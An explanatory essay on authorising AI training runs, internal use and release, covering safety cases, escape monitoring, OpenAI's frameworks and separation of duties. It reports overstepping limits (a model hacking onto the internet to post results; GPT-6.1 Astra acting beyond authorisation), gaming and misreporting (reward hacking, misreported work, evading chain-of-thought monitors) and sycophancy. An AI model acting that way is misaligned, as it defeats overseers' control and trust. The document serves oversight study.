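> It is very unlikely that 400 runs of checkpoint 1180, with the cyber filter off, will harm anyone outside the environment. To cause harm, an agent would have to escape and then act before staff stopped it. The boundary makes escape unlikely, and the monitor should catch most escapes that do happen. In tests, the checkpoint made 300 two-hour attempts to escape and failed every time. Staff also planted 200 simulated breaches in old transcripts, and the monitor caught 194. In a drill, the engineer on call stopped all runs within four minutes.

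The evidence is weaker than it looks. If the true chance of escape were 1 per cent per attempt, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the escape attempts cannot comfortably rule out that rate. At 1 per cent, 400 runs would produce four escapes on average. The monitor missed 3 per cent of the planted breaches, so the expected number of unnoticed escapes is 4 × 0.03, or 0.12. This means there is roughly a one in nine chance that at least one agent escapes unnoticed, which few people would call "very unlikely".

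The estimate may be too high, because an agent busy with an ordinary task should try less hard to escape than one told to escape. It may also be too low, because multiplying the numbers assumes that the monitor catches real escapes as often as planted ones, and an agent skilled enough to get out may also be good at hiding. The holder can't settle this from the safety case alone, but she can ask for fewer runs. Cutting the test to 40 runs would lower the chance of an unnoticed escape to about 1 per cent on the same assumptions.

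Anthropic has published sketches of the arguments safety cases might use, and says a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably out of reach, but that a good case would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. There is no agreed method for doing this yet. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that such cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, and list open research questions about how to write and use them.

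### OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement learning

In late September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning that it hopes will develop into safety cases. In them, OpenAI relies on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and asks for evidence about each.

For alignment, OpenAI wants developers to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as by tampering with the test instead of solving the task. The guidelines recommend that both people and AI agents review the training data, and that developers adjust graders to penalise models that try to exploit their environment. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists other headings, including analysis of earlier runs and worst-case stress tests.

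Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which the work cannot go ahead. If a model can tell a test from real use, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. The Indian Express also reports a rule that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well while still cheating, and the monitors that read this reasoning would lose their best source of warnings.

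The main evidence for containment comes from using the run's own checkpoints to red-team sandboxes and nearby services. OpenAI asks for live monitoring with high recall, meaning it misses very few bad actions even if it raises more false alarms. A priority alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the affected run.

The guidelines also say that before a run, staff should write down how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the run. Developers should be able to pause the run or roll it back to an earlier checkpoint, and should give a complete account of the risks that remain. These measures cover much of what a test authorisation needs, including named approvers and stop conditions, but they apply to a training run as a whole.

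The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In thezvi's view, they also have a gap in how they count incidents. He would count an attempt to do something forbidden even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This seems right for a safety case, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard. In the invented example, an agent that tried to escape during an ordinary task would undermine the assumption that such agents try less hard.

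Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, makes a more basic complaint about what happens when the evidence is weak. He reads OpenAI's default position as that training must take place and the company will try to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks people expect a developer to train only if it can first guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. The disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. A team can follow every listed good practice and still be unable to show that its run is safe, and under a test authorisation, the holder would then refuse.

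OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft engineer can usually predict how a redesigned part will behave from what is known about the old one, but a training run is meant to produce a model that can do things its predecessor could not, so the evidence available beforehand always comes from weaker systems. Thezvi suspects that even full compliance would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, although he thinks it would be a great improvement on current practice.

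By November OpenAI had put some of its aims into practice. It said that it had introduced safety cases, that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It also began to treat a model's *monitorability* as something to measure, both during training and before deployment. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. A monitor that worked well on the last checkpoint may work less well on the next, so it is useful for the holder to ask whether it still works.

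### When the team that wants the run writes the case

The people best able to write a safety case for a training run are generally those who have spent months preparing the run. They choose which tests to report and decide when the evidence is sufficient. Even if they are honest, their case can favour going ahead, because researchers who expect a run to be safe tend to check bad results more carefully than good ones, and a deadline is a more immediate concern than a possible accident.

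There is some evidence that such pressure has affected decisions. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw messages describing their concerns.

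David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a similar complaint after he resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he says the company moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, and he blames its culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint raises a problem for proposals to add a new form, such as a safety case, because a hurried team can fill it in badly.

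OpenAI's guidelines include several remedies, most obviously approval from outside the team. This helps less if the approvers also want the run to start, as a research lead and a chief scientist may well do. OpenAI has also begun to let outside assessors check specific claims. For example, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how Apollo Research will test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

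Written dissent takes fewer resources and could begin at once. Before a run, staff can hold a *pre-mortem*, in which they imagine that the run has failed and explain why. This lets them raise doubts without accusing a colleague of carelessness. But the two employees who emailed their executives had dissented in writing, and by their account nothing changed. The holder should therefore have to answer each objection in writing before signing, and keep the answer with the authorisation.

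Fixing the pass marks before anyone sees the results would also help. OpenAI's thresholds for test awareness could work this way, and a team could do the same for the monitor's miss rate or the number of escape attempts. If the team in the invented case had agreed in advance to keep the chance of an unnoticed escape below 2 per cent, that limit would have allowed 40 runs but not 400. The team could still ask for a looser limit afterwards, but it would have to do so openly, and the holder would have to sign for the change.

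## Authorising internal use and public release

Once testers have finished with a model, its developer decides whether to let its own staff use it, and later whether to release it to customers. Internal use has its own risks, because staff can connect the model to things that no customer could, such as the company's source code, and they often start using it when nobody yet has much experience of how it behaves. A developer can easily overlook these risks and treat the first decision as a rehearsal for the second, since staff are few and known to the company, and giving them access looks like a small step.

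### What changes when staff start using a model

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, which it calls research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage it evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and it requires a safety review before the model can move to the next stage.

OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves from training to internal deployment. During training, OpenAI is less certain that the model is aligned, so it depends heavily on the sandbox and the monitors. In internal deployment, employees can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A sandbox that blocked all of these would make the model useless for most office work, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding system, and live monitoring for attempts to get round security restrictions or send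 sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

The biggest change at public release is who uses the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats harm by a malicious user separately from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own. Both can happen inside the company, where an employee could misuse a version without the public guardrails. But a developer that releases a model to millions of strangers has to assume that some will try to misuse it, so refusals, filters and identity checks matter more. The developer also has less control over what the model can access, because customers connect it to their own computers and accounts.

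Internal use carries a separate danger because the model may help to build its successors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's analysis of how a model could alter evaluation code, introduce flaws into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. Such actions might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, yet weaken the safety measures for later models. Whoever authorises internal use should therefore decide specifically whether the model may work on training code, graders or monitors, rather than give it general permission to help with programming.

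*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal release that went wrong in the first half of 2026. OpenAI had opened a model trained for long tasks to limited internal use, and paused access after the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Transformer reports that the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control.

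OpenAI concludes that the episode reinforces the value of releasing models gradually and learning from use. The episode exposed gaps in the tests that might otherwise have lasted until public release. But the model acted on a public website, so it exposed people outside the company to an experiment that OpenAI regarded as internal. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who were not aboard. Restricting a model to a small group of users limits the damage only if what the model can access is also restricted.

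### Who decides, and who only advises

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's most detailed public account of how it decides whether to release a model. It covers three areas in which a model could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the *High* threshold in an area if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the *Critical* threshold if it could create a new kind of danger.

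Before a covered release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, uses this report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions.

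The group cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group taking part; in the framework's wording, the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Under the three-part scheme, the chief executive or delegate holds the release authorisation, and the advisory group provides evidence. This makes one identifiable person answerable for the result, but a well-founded objection may have no effect unless the executive accepts it or the board intervenes. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. With little extra work, it could also require an executive who rejects the group's advice to write down why before the release goes ahead.

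OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less complete for internal use than for public release. It covers a system used only by staff if it is a substantial advance in capability. A model at the High threshold for hacking needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and a model at the Critical threshold in any area needs safeguards while it is still in development. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also complained that OpenAI did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, which makes the framework a weak commitment. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

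Anthropic and Google DeepMind arranged the decision differently in their published 2025 rules. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the table below records the earlier arrangement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case for general release once a model reaches certain capability levels, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before release. Google DeepMind also extended this kind of review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

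| Role | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and, if needed, a Safeguards Report | Staff, in similar reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, in a safety case |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Experts inside and outside the company | Left to Google's internal governance |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate" corporate governance body |
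| Can overrule, or learns of the decision first | Board can reverse it | Board and trust receive it before it takes effect | Left to Google's internal governance |

Anthropic's rule guaranteed that the board would see a decision in time to object. OpenAI's board has an explicit power to reverse a decision, but that power is of little use if the directors learn of the release from the news. A stronger procedure would give the board both notice before a release and the power to stop it. thezvi would go further and put veto points at many levels, including the board and the technical staff.

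In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The safety review itself is compulsory, but on this wording a model could move from research to internal use without the group ever discussing it. The word "may" is clearer where the board "may" reverse a decision, because there it gives the board a power to use when it chooses. The 2025 framework is firmer about the group's role in the releases it covers, since the group always receives the Capabilities Report. OpenAI may have chosen looser words in the post because the three stages include many minor decisions that would overwhelm a senior panel. It could remove the doubt without sending those decisions to the group by listing the cases that must go there, such as any model that gains access to training code.

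The advisory group "may opt" to ask independent experts about the evidence. OpenAI arranges outside testing if it judges that a release warrants it and testers are available.

### Putting the accepted risk in writing

Whoever approves a release accepts the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to document why that risk is acceptable. OpenAI published this second framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for serious harm than the *Preparedness Framework* does, and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

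If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring it down. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve continued development and internal use, and may deploy the model. The written justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being true. An invented one for a public release of checkpoint 1180 might read:

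> We accept the risk that a customer will use this version to attack a poorly defended company. The cyber filter blocked 985 of 1,000 harmful requests in testing, and the version adds little to what attackers can do with older tools. This reasoning fails if anyone publishes a reliable way past the filter, if we let the model run programs on customers' machines, or if new tests show that it can attack well-defended systems unaided.

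This argument does not depend on the filter alone, but a reader can still disagree with it, because fifteen harmful requests in a thousand got past the filter and a persistent attacker can send many thousands. A colleague who later wants to let the model run programs can see that the justification no longer covers it, which they could not see from a bare statement that the risk is acceptable.

The requirement is an incomplete guide for internal use, because OpenAI's second framework applies to externally released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The case of the long-task model that posted its results on GitHub suggests that every internal release of a new model should have a justification of this kind, even if only a page long.

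### Checking that the released version is the tested one

Testing a system changes it, and somebody has to undo those changes before release. Failure to do so led to a collision at London Waterloo on 15 August 2017, when a passenger train leaving the station hit a stationary engineering train at about 13 miles an hour. The collision damaged both trains but injured nobody.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2018 that wrongly set points, the movable rails that steer trains between tracks, had sent a train off its route. Engineers had been testing signalling changes for a project to increase a station's capacity. Their test equipment no longer matched the signalling, because designers had altered the signalling after designing the equipment. To get round this, someone added temporary wiring without the safeguards that Network Rail's testing standards required. The wiring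 was still in place when passenger trains ran, and it caused the points to be wrongly set. The investigators saw parallels with the 1988 Clapham Junction collision, which killed 35 people after a technician left a loose wire in a signal circuit.

The extra wiring at Waterloo was outside the controlled design, so to find it an inspector needed to compare the approved drawings with the equipment itself, not just with each other. An AI release needs the same kind of check, because an engineer in a hurry may have changed a setting to make a failing test pass and told nobody.

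Developers routinely alter AI models for testing, often deliberately. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, which may mean training a separate variant. Customers may therefore receive a different version from the one used in those tests. The holder needs to know that both versions came from the same checkpoint, and that the safeguard tests used the exact configuration that will be sold.

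The next table continues the invented example. Checkpoint 1180 has finished its tests in environment 7, and the company now wants to offer it to customers.

| Item | During testing | At release | How to check the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint 1180 and a variant trained not to refuse | Checkpoint 1180 only | Compare the hash of the file on the customer servers with the test record |
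| Cyber filter | Off | On | Send requests that it should block, from an ordinary customer account |
| System prompt | Described a hacking exercise | The prompt from the safeguard tests | Compare the two texts word for word |
| Tools | Command line and package library | Web search only | List every tool the model can call, then try one that should fail |
| Accounts | Four test accounts with no usage limits | All four closed | Try to log in to each |

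Someone who did not make the changes should do these checks, after the last change and before the first customer uses the system. An engineer who switched off a filter will probably remember that, but she is less likely to remember that a colleague changed a second copy of its settings for her.

Developers also release versions of a model that nobody has tested in full, such as one shrunk to make it cheaper to run or one trained a little further. If the original model was below the High threshold, OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for these versions unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This is reasonable for catastrophic risks, since a compressed model is seldom better at designing weapons than the original. It works poorly for everyday behaviour, which a little extra training can change a great deal.

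### GPT-4o, released despite testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the model could also validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but it thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter.

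Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They had no score to support them, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The company relied on the evaluation and trial results, released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and training had just taught the model to produce answers that people liked. A flattering model should do well in such a trial, so a good result was almost no evidence of whether the model flattered. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

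OpenAI had published its current *Preparedness Framework* ten days before the update went out, but this formal risk procedure would have been little help because sycophancy is not among its three areas of severe harm. A developer therefore needs a way to block a release over ordinary bad behaviour. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI undertook to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative or user trials looked good.

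A tester's doubt should delay a release long enough for staff to test for the suspected problem. Testers should not each have a veto, since in a large group somebody will nearly always dislike a new model. To check for sycophancy, staff could have given the model a few hundred bad business plans, presented half as the user's own and half as a stranger's, and compared the verdicts. That would probably have taken days, but the update was not urgent, and the delay would have done much less harm than releasing the update to all ChatGPT users and then withdrawing it.

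### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back after internal tests

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own alignment tests. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that the model did not meet its standards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

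Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, identified two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. It went beyond what users had authorised, for instance by continuing without asking permission or by using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It performed worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in both respects.

The model had also become less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less easily on difficult tasks. This improvement may help to explain the problem. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. When an agent is blocked, it can stop and ask or look for a way around the obstacle, and training that rewards finished tasks encourages it to look for a way around. A single score for usefulness could have hidden the decline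 in staying within scope, but OpenAI measured the two qualities separately.

The people who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had a much easier case to make than the GPT-4o testers, because they could point to specific tests and to an earlier model that had done better. The decision not to launch Astra also shows that evidence can stop a major launch without any claim that the model might kill thousands of people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. That is probably the right attitude, because staff will report bad results more readily if cancelling a launch is treated as normal.

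Outsiders cannot easily tell, however, what standard was applied or whether it changed. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company, as quoted by thezvi, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have had a milder form of it, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem with scope. Without a public pass mark set in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model was better or the standard was lower.

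The later results are also harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, so an unchanged score may conceal a decline. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Thezvi argues that similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because tests should become more misleading as models improve. Transluce, one of four outside organisations OpenAI is bringing in, plans to study in 2027 how the company uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for public release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

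Cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra left open how OpenAI's own staff could use it. Jain said that the company wants its models to be safe both internally and for customers, but that models it ships to users face an "extremely high bar". A lower bar for internal use makes sense for a fault such as rudeness, but less so for a model that exceeds its permissions, because employees can give it access to more valuable systems than most customers can. The holder should therefore reconsider internal use whenever a model fails its public release, and could restrict the model to a sandbox while researchers look for the cause. OpenAI planned such an investigation and intended to reuse the same base model with further reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

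### Limited release

A developer can also release only some of a model's capabilities, or limit who can use them. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Defenders want this ability so they can find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, which means that withholding it from everyone also has a drawback.

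OpenAI responded by splitting the release. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that the company would restrict the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI tightened this approach for GPT-6.2 Astra. It planned to reduce cyber refusals at launch only for a group it had separately approved, under a programme called Daybreak Red. Approval covers a particular field and use, and OpenAI still monitors these users and restricts the most dangerous kinds of help.

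The developer's safety argument for public release is that the safeguards will stop a malicious user. For the approved group, the developer has removed some of those safeguards and argues instead that the users are trustworthy. The *Preparedness Framework* calls this trust-based access and suggests supporting it with identity checks, usage limits and measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts. A stolen password undermines this argument because the thief gets the more dangerous version and is treated as a trusted user. The two releases therefore need separate authorisations, each with its own list of users, functions and conditions.

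Limited release also gives the developer evidence from real use before most people are exposed, but only about what the developer measures. OpenAI's limited trial of the GPT-4o update missed the fault because it measured whether users were pleased. Before opening a model to a first group, staff should write down which problems they are looking for and how many people or tasks they would need to detect them. If a serious fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

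A small trial can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. A manager adds one more team, then a partner company, and each addition looks minor. If the authorisation names the group of users, every extension needs a signature, and the holder can ask what the first users found.

### Rollback

The GPT-4o withdrawal shows how quickly a developer can act when it still has the old version. By Sunday 27 April 2025 OpenAI could see that the updated model was flattering users too much. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The prompt change was useful because it was fast, but it left the faulty weights in service.

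OpenAI's framework calls for rollback procedures, and for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. These requirements can conflict. A dangerous release should need several signatures, but a single person on call should be able to withdraw it. The release authorisation can resolve this in advance by naming the version to return to and the people who may order the return.

To roll back an update, staff need the old weights and the matching prompt, filter settings and tool permissions, because nobody has tested the older model with newer tools. They should practise the switch before the release and leave enough computing power free to run the old version for every user. The old version has its own faults, and rolling back will reopen any security problem that the update fixed.

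Rolling back a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it could not take back the advice that people had acted on. Internal models leave even more behind, because the code they wrote stays in the company's systems after the company withdraws them. If OpenAI's worry about corrupted research software is justified, the developer needs to know which model version wrote each piece of code, so that engineers can find and recheck the work of a model they no longer trust.

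## Why different people should hold the authorisations

If one experienced engineer sealed the environment, ran the tests and approved the release, a network route missing from her list of paths would probably stay missing through all three decisions. A second person might overlook it too, but would have some chance of starting from a different list. Splitting the decisions would mean waiting for colleagues who know the model less well than she does.

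### The rule, and how software can enforce it

For an AI system, separation of duties means that nobody may approve a version they helped to make, whether they worked on its weights, prompt, filters or network settings. A reviewer who corrects a line of a change has helped to make it, so somebody else has to approve it.

Programmers already have tools that require a second person to approve a change. They keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records each edit and the account that made it. An engineer proposes a change as a *pull request*, and the repository can block it from being merged into the main copy until a different account approves it. The same mechanism can protect a system prompt or a file of network rules. For weights, the program that loads a model onto the servers could reject any checkpoint that lacks a signature from someone outside the team that trained it.

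These controls have gaps. An administrator can often switch the rule off, so doing that should also require a second approver. One person may also control two accounts, and coding agents make this more common. For example, an engineer asks an agent for a change, the agent opens the pull request from its own account, and the engineer approves it. The repository then shows two parties, although one person requested and approved the change. The rule should therefore count whoever instructed the agent as an author.

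Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a working version of this separation at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. The company divides its software work among five automated agents and withholds particular powers from each. One agent plans a change but cannot approve its own plan or write the code. Another builds only what a person has approved and cannot merge it into a release. A third reviews the result, and a fourth can deploy an approved version to the test servers but not to customers. The fifth tidies the records after people have released the version to the public.

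In an audit covering 26 pieces of work, five pull requests reached the last gate before a test release. Three passed and two were stopped. In one case, someone made an edit after the approval, and the workflow did not accept the earlier approval or test results. This is one company's account of its own system, with no comparison group, so it shows that the arrangement can work but gives little indication of how often it prevents harm.

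The most useful point in the paper is probably that the controls differ in strength. A program checks that each approval comes from an authorised person and matches the current version, but some of the other prohibitions exist only in the agents' written instructions. If an agent has been told not to merge code but holds a password that would let it do so, only its obedience to that instruction keeps its role separate from the approver's. As with a network route, the developer should remove the agent's ability to merge code as well as forbidding it.

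Documents need the same protection if agents act on them. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk policy the company replaced long before. The paper's system makes each person a viewer, editor or reviewer of a document, a folder or a whole library, and applies separation of duties to the approval of new versions for agents to use. It also links successive versions by their hashes, which reveals tampering but does not prevent it.

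### Advice, joint approval and veto

The second person can have different amounts of power over the decision. An adviser, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, gives an opinion that the decision-maker can reject. Joint approval requires both people to sign before the work goes ahead, while a veto lets it go ahead unless the second person objects.

OpenAI has experience of all these arrangements. In 2023 it described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, whose approval was needed before either company deployed a model above a certain capability. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. The board dealt only with deployment, not with whether to train a model. More recently, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, together with its full board of directors, the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

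The committee has used this authority. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this encouraging but points out that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. Without the reasons, it is hard to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or just wanted more time to review.

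The practical difference between joint approval and a veto is what happens when the reviewer doesn't reply. If the reviewer is on holiday, for example, the work waits under joint approval but goes ahead under a veto. Joint approval is therefore better for starting a test with the safeguards off or for releasing a model, because a missing reply should not count as consent to either.

Stopping work already under way should need only one person, as a rollback does. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. They also mention rocket launches, where controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

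Each extra reviewer who can veto a change makes it more likely that a sound change will be rejected. Suppose each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of sound changes by mistake. Two reviewers will then block 19 per cent of sound changes (1 − 0.9²), and five will block 41 per cent. If a developer demands five signatures for every edit to a prompt, its staff will soon look for ways round the process, so it should reserve that requirement for changes that could do serious harm.

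### Evidence, managers and money

A second signature adds little if the second signer depends on the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues take a test of independence from NASA. They write that NASA has a technically, managerially and financially independent team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

*Technical independence* means that the reviewer gathers her own evidence. In environment 7, the second engineer would choose her own tools and scan the network before reading her colleague's list of paths.

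*Managerial independence* means that the reviewer's boss does not need the change to be approved. A security engineer who reports to the head of the training team can disagree with a colleague fairly easily, but she will find it harder to disagree with the head of the team, who decides on her promotion.

*Financial independence* means that the reviewer's budget and pay do not depend on the decision. This is the hardest kind of independence to arrange inside an AI company, where staff often own shares and a long delay could cost the security lead as much as the research lead. As a partial remedy, an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) records a requirement that the company's board consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security questions. But this requirement binds the directors, who see a case only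 after other people who own shares have prepared the evidence.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose two people check a change, and each misses 20 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Out of 1,000 faults, the pair would let through 40, compared with 200 for one checker.

The errors are independent only if the second checker does no worse on the faults that the first one missed than on any others. That is seldom true, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Statisticians measure the connection with a correlation, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two people always miss the same faults. If both checkers have a miss rate *p* and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, then:

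chance that both miss = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The pair now lets through 120 faults in 1,000, three times as many as before, although each person still misses the same share of faults.

A correlation of 0.5 would result if the second checker copied the first one's verdict on half of the faults and judged the rest independently. If each checker alone misses 20 per cent of faults, both miss 10 per cent through copying (0.5 × 0.2) and another 2 per cent through independent errors (0.5 × 0.04), for a total of 12 per cent. A third checker who copies on the same half lowers the miss rate only to 10.4 per cent, and no number of further checkers of this kind can bring it below 10. Real checkers will not behave so neatly, but many signatures from people who think alike clearly give less protection than their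 number suggests.

By the same arithmetic, a weaker reviewer can be the better choice. If the first checker misses 20 per cent of faults, a second who misses 40 per cent, but whose errors are independent of the first's, brings the joint miss rate down to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. A second checker as skilled as the first, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, brings it down only to 12 per cent. A team choosing a second checker should give at least as much weight to how differently that person would approach the problem as to their expertise.

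Several things can make two authorisers' errors correlate. If both read the same test report, neither will notice a test that the report left out. If they share a manager, they both know which answer she wants. A shared deadline leads them to skip the slow checks, which are likely to be the same for both. If they both ask the same AI model to look for problems, they will both miss the problems it misses.

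A developer can estimate the correlation instead of guessing it. Engineers could plant 100 known faults in copies of old changes and have two people check them separately. If each person missed 20 faults, including 12 that both missed, the correlation would be (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.5. An estimate from only 100 faults would be rough, but good enough to identify a second check that was almost worthless.

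### Evidence from railways, hospitals and software teams

A second check would very probably have prevented the Clapham Junction collision of 1988. For about two weeks, a wire that a technician had left loose touched nothing and the signal worked. Then further work in the same room moved the wire so that it made contact, and the signal stopped turning red when there was a train ahead.

The public inquiry led by Anthony Hidden found that nobody had done an independent *wire count*, in which someone other than the installer compares the number of wires on each terminal with the drawing. A count would have revealed the extra wire, which a circuit test could not find because the circuit was working at the time. The second check therefore needed a different method as well as a different person. The technician had also had only one day off in the previous thirteen weeks, which is a good reason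 not to rely on the person who made a change to find their own mistakes.

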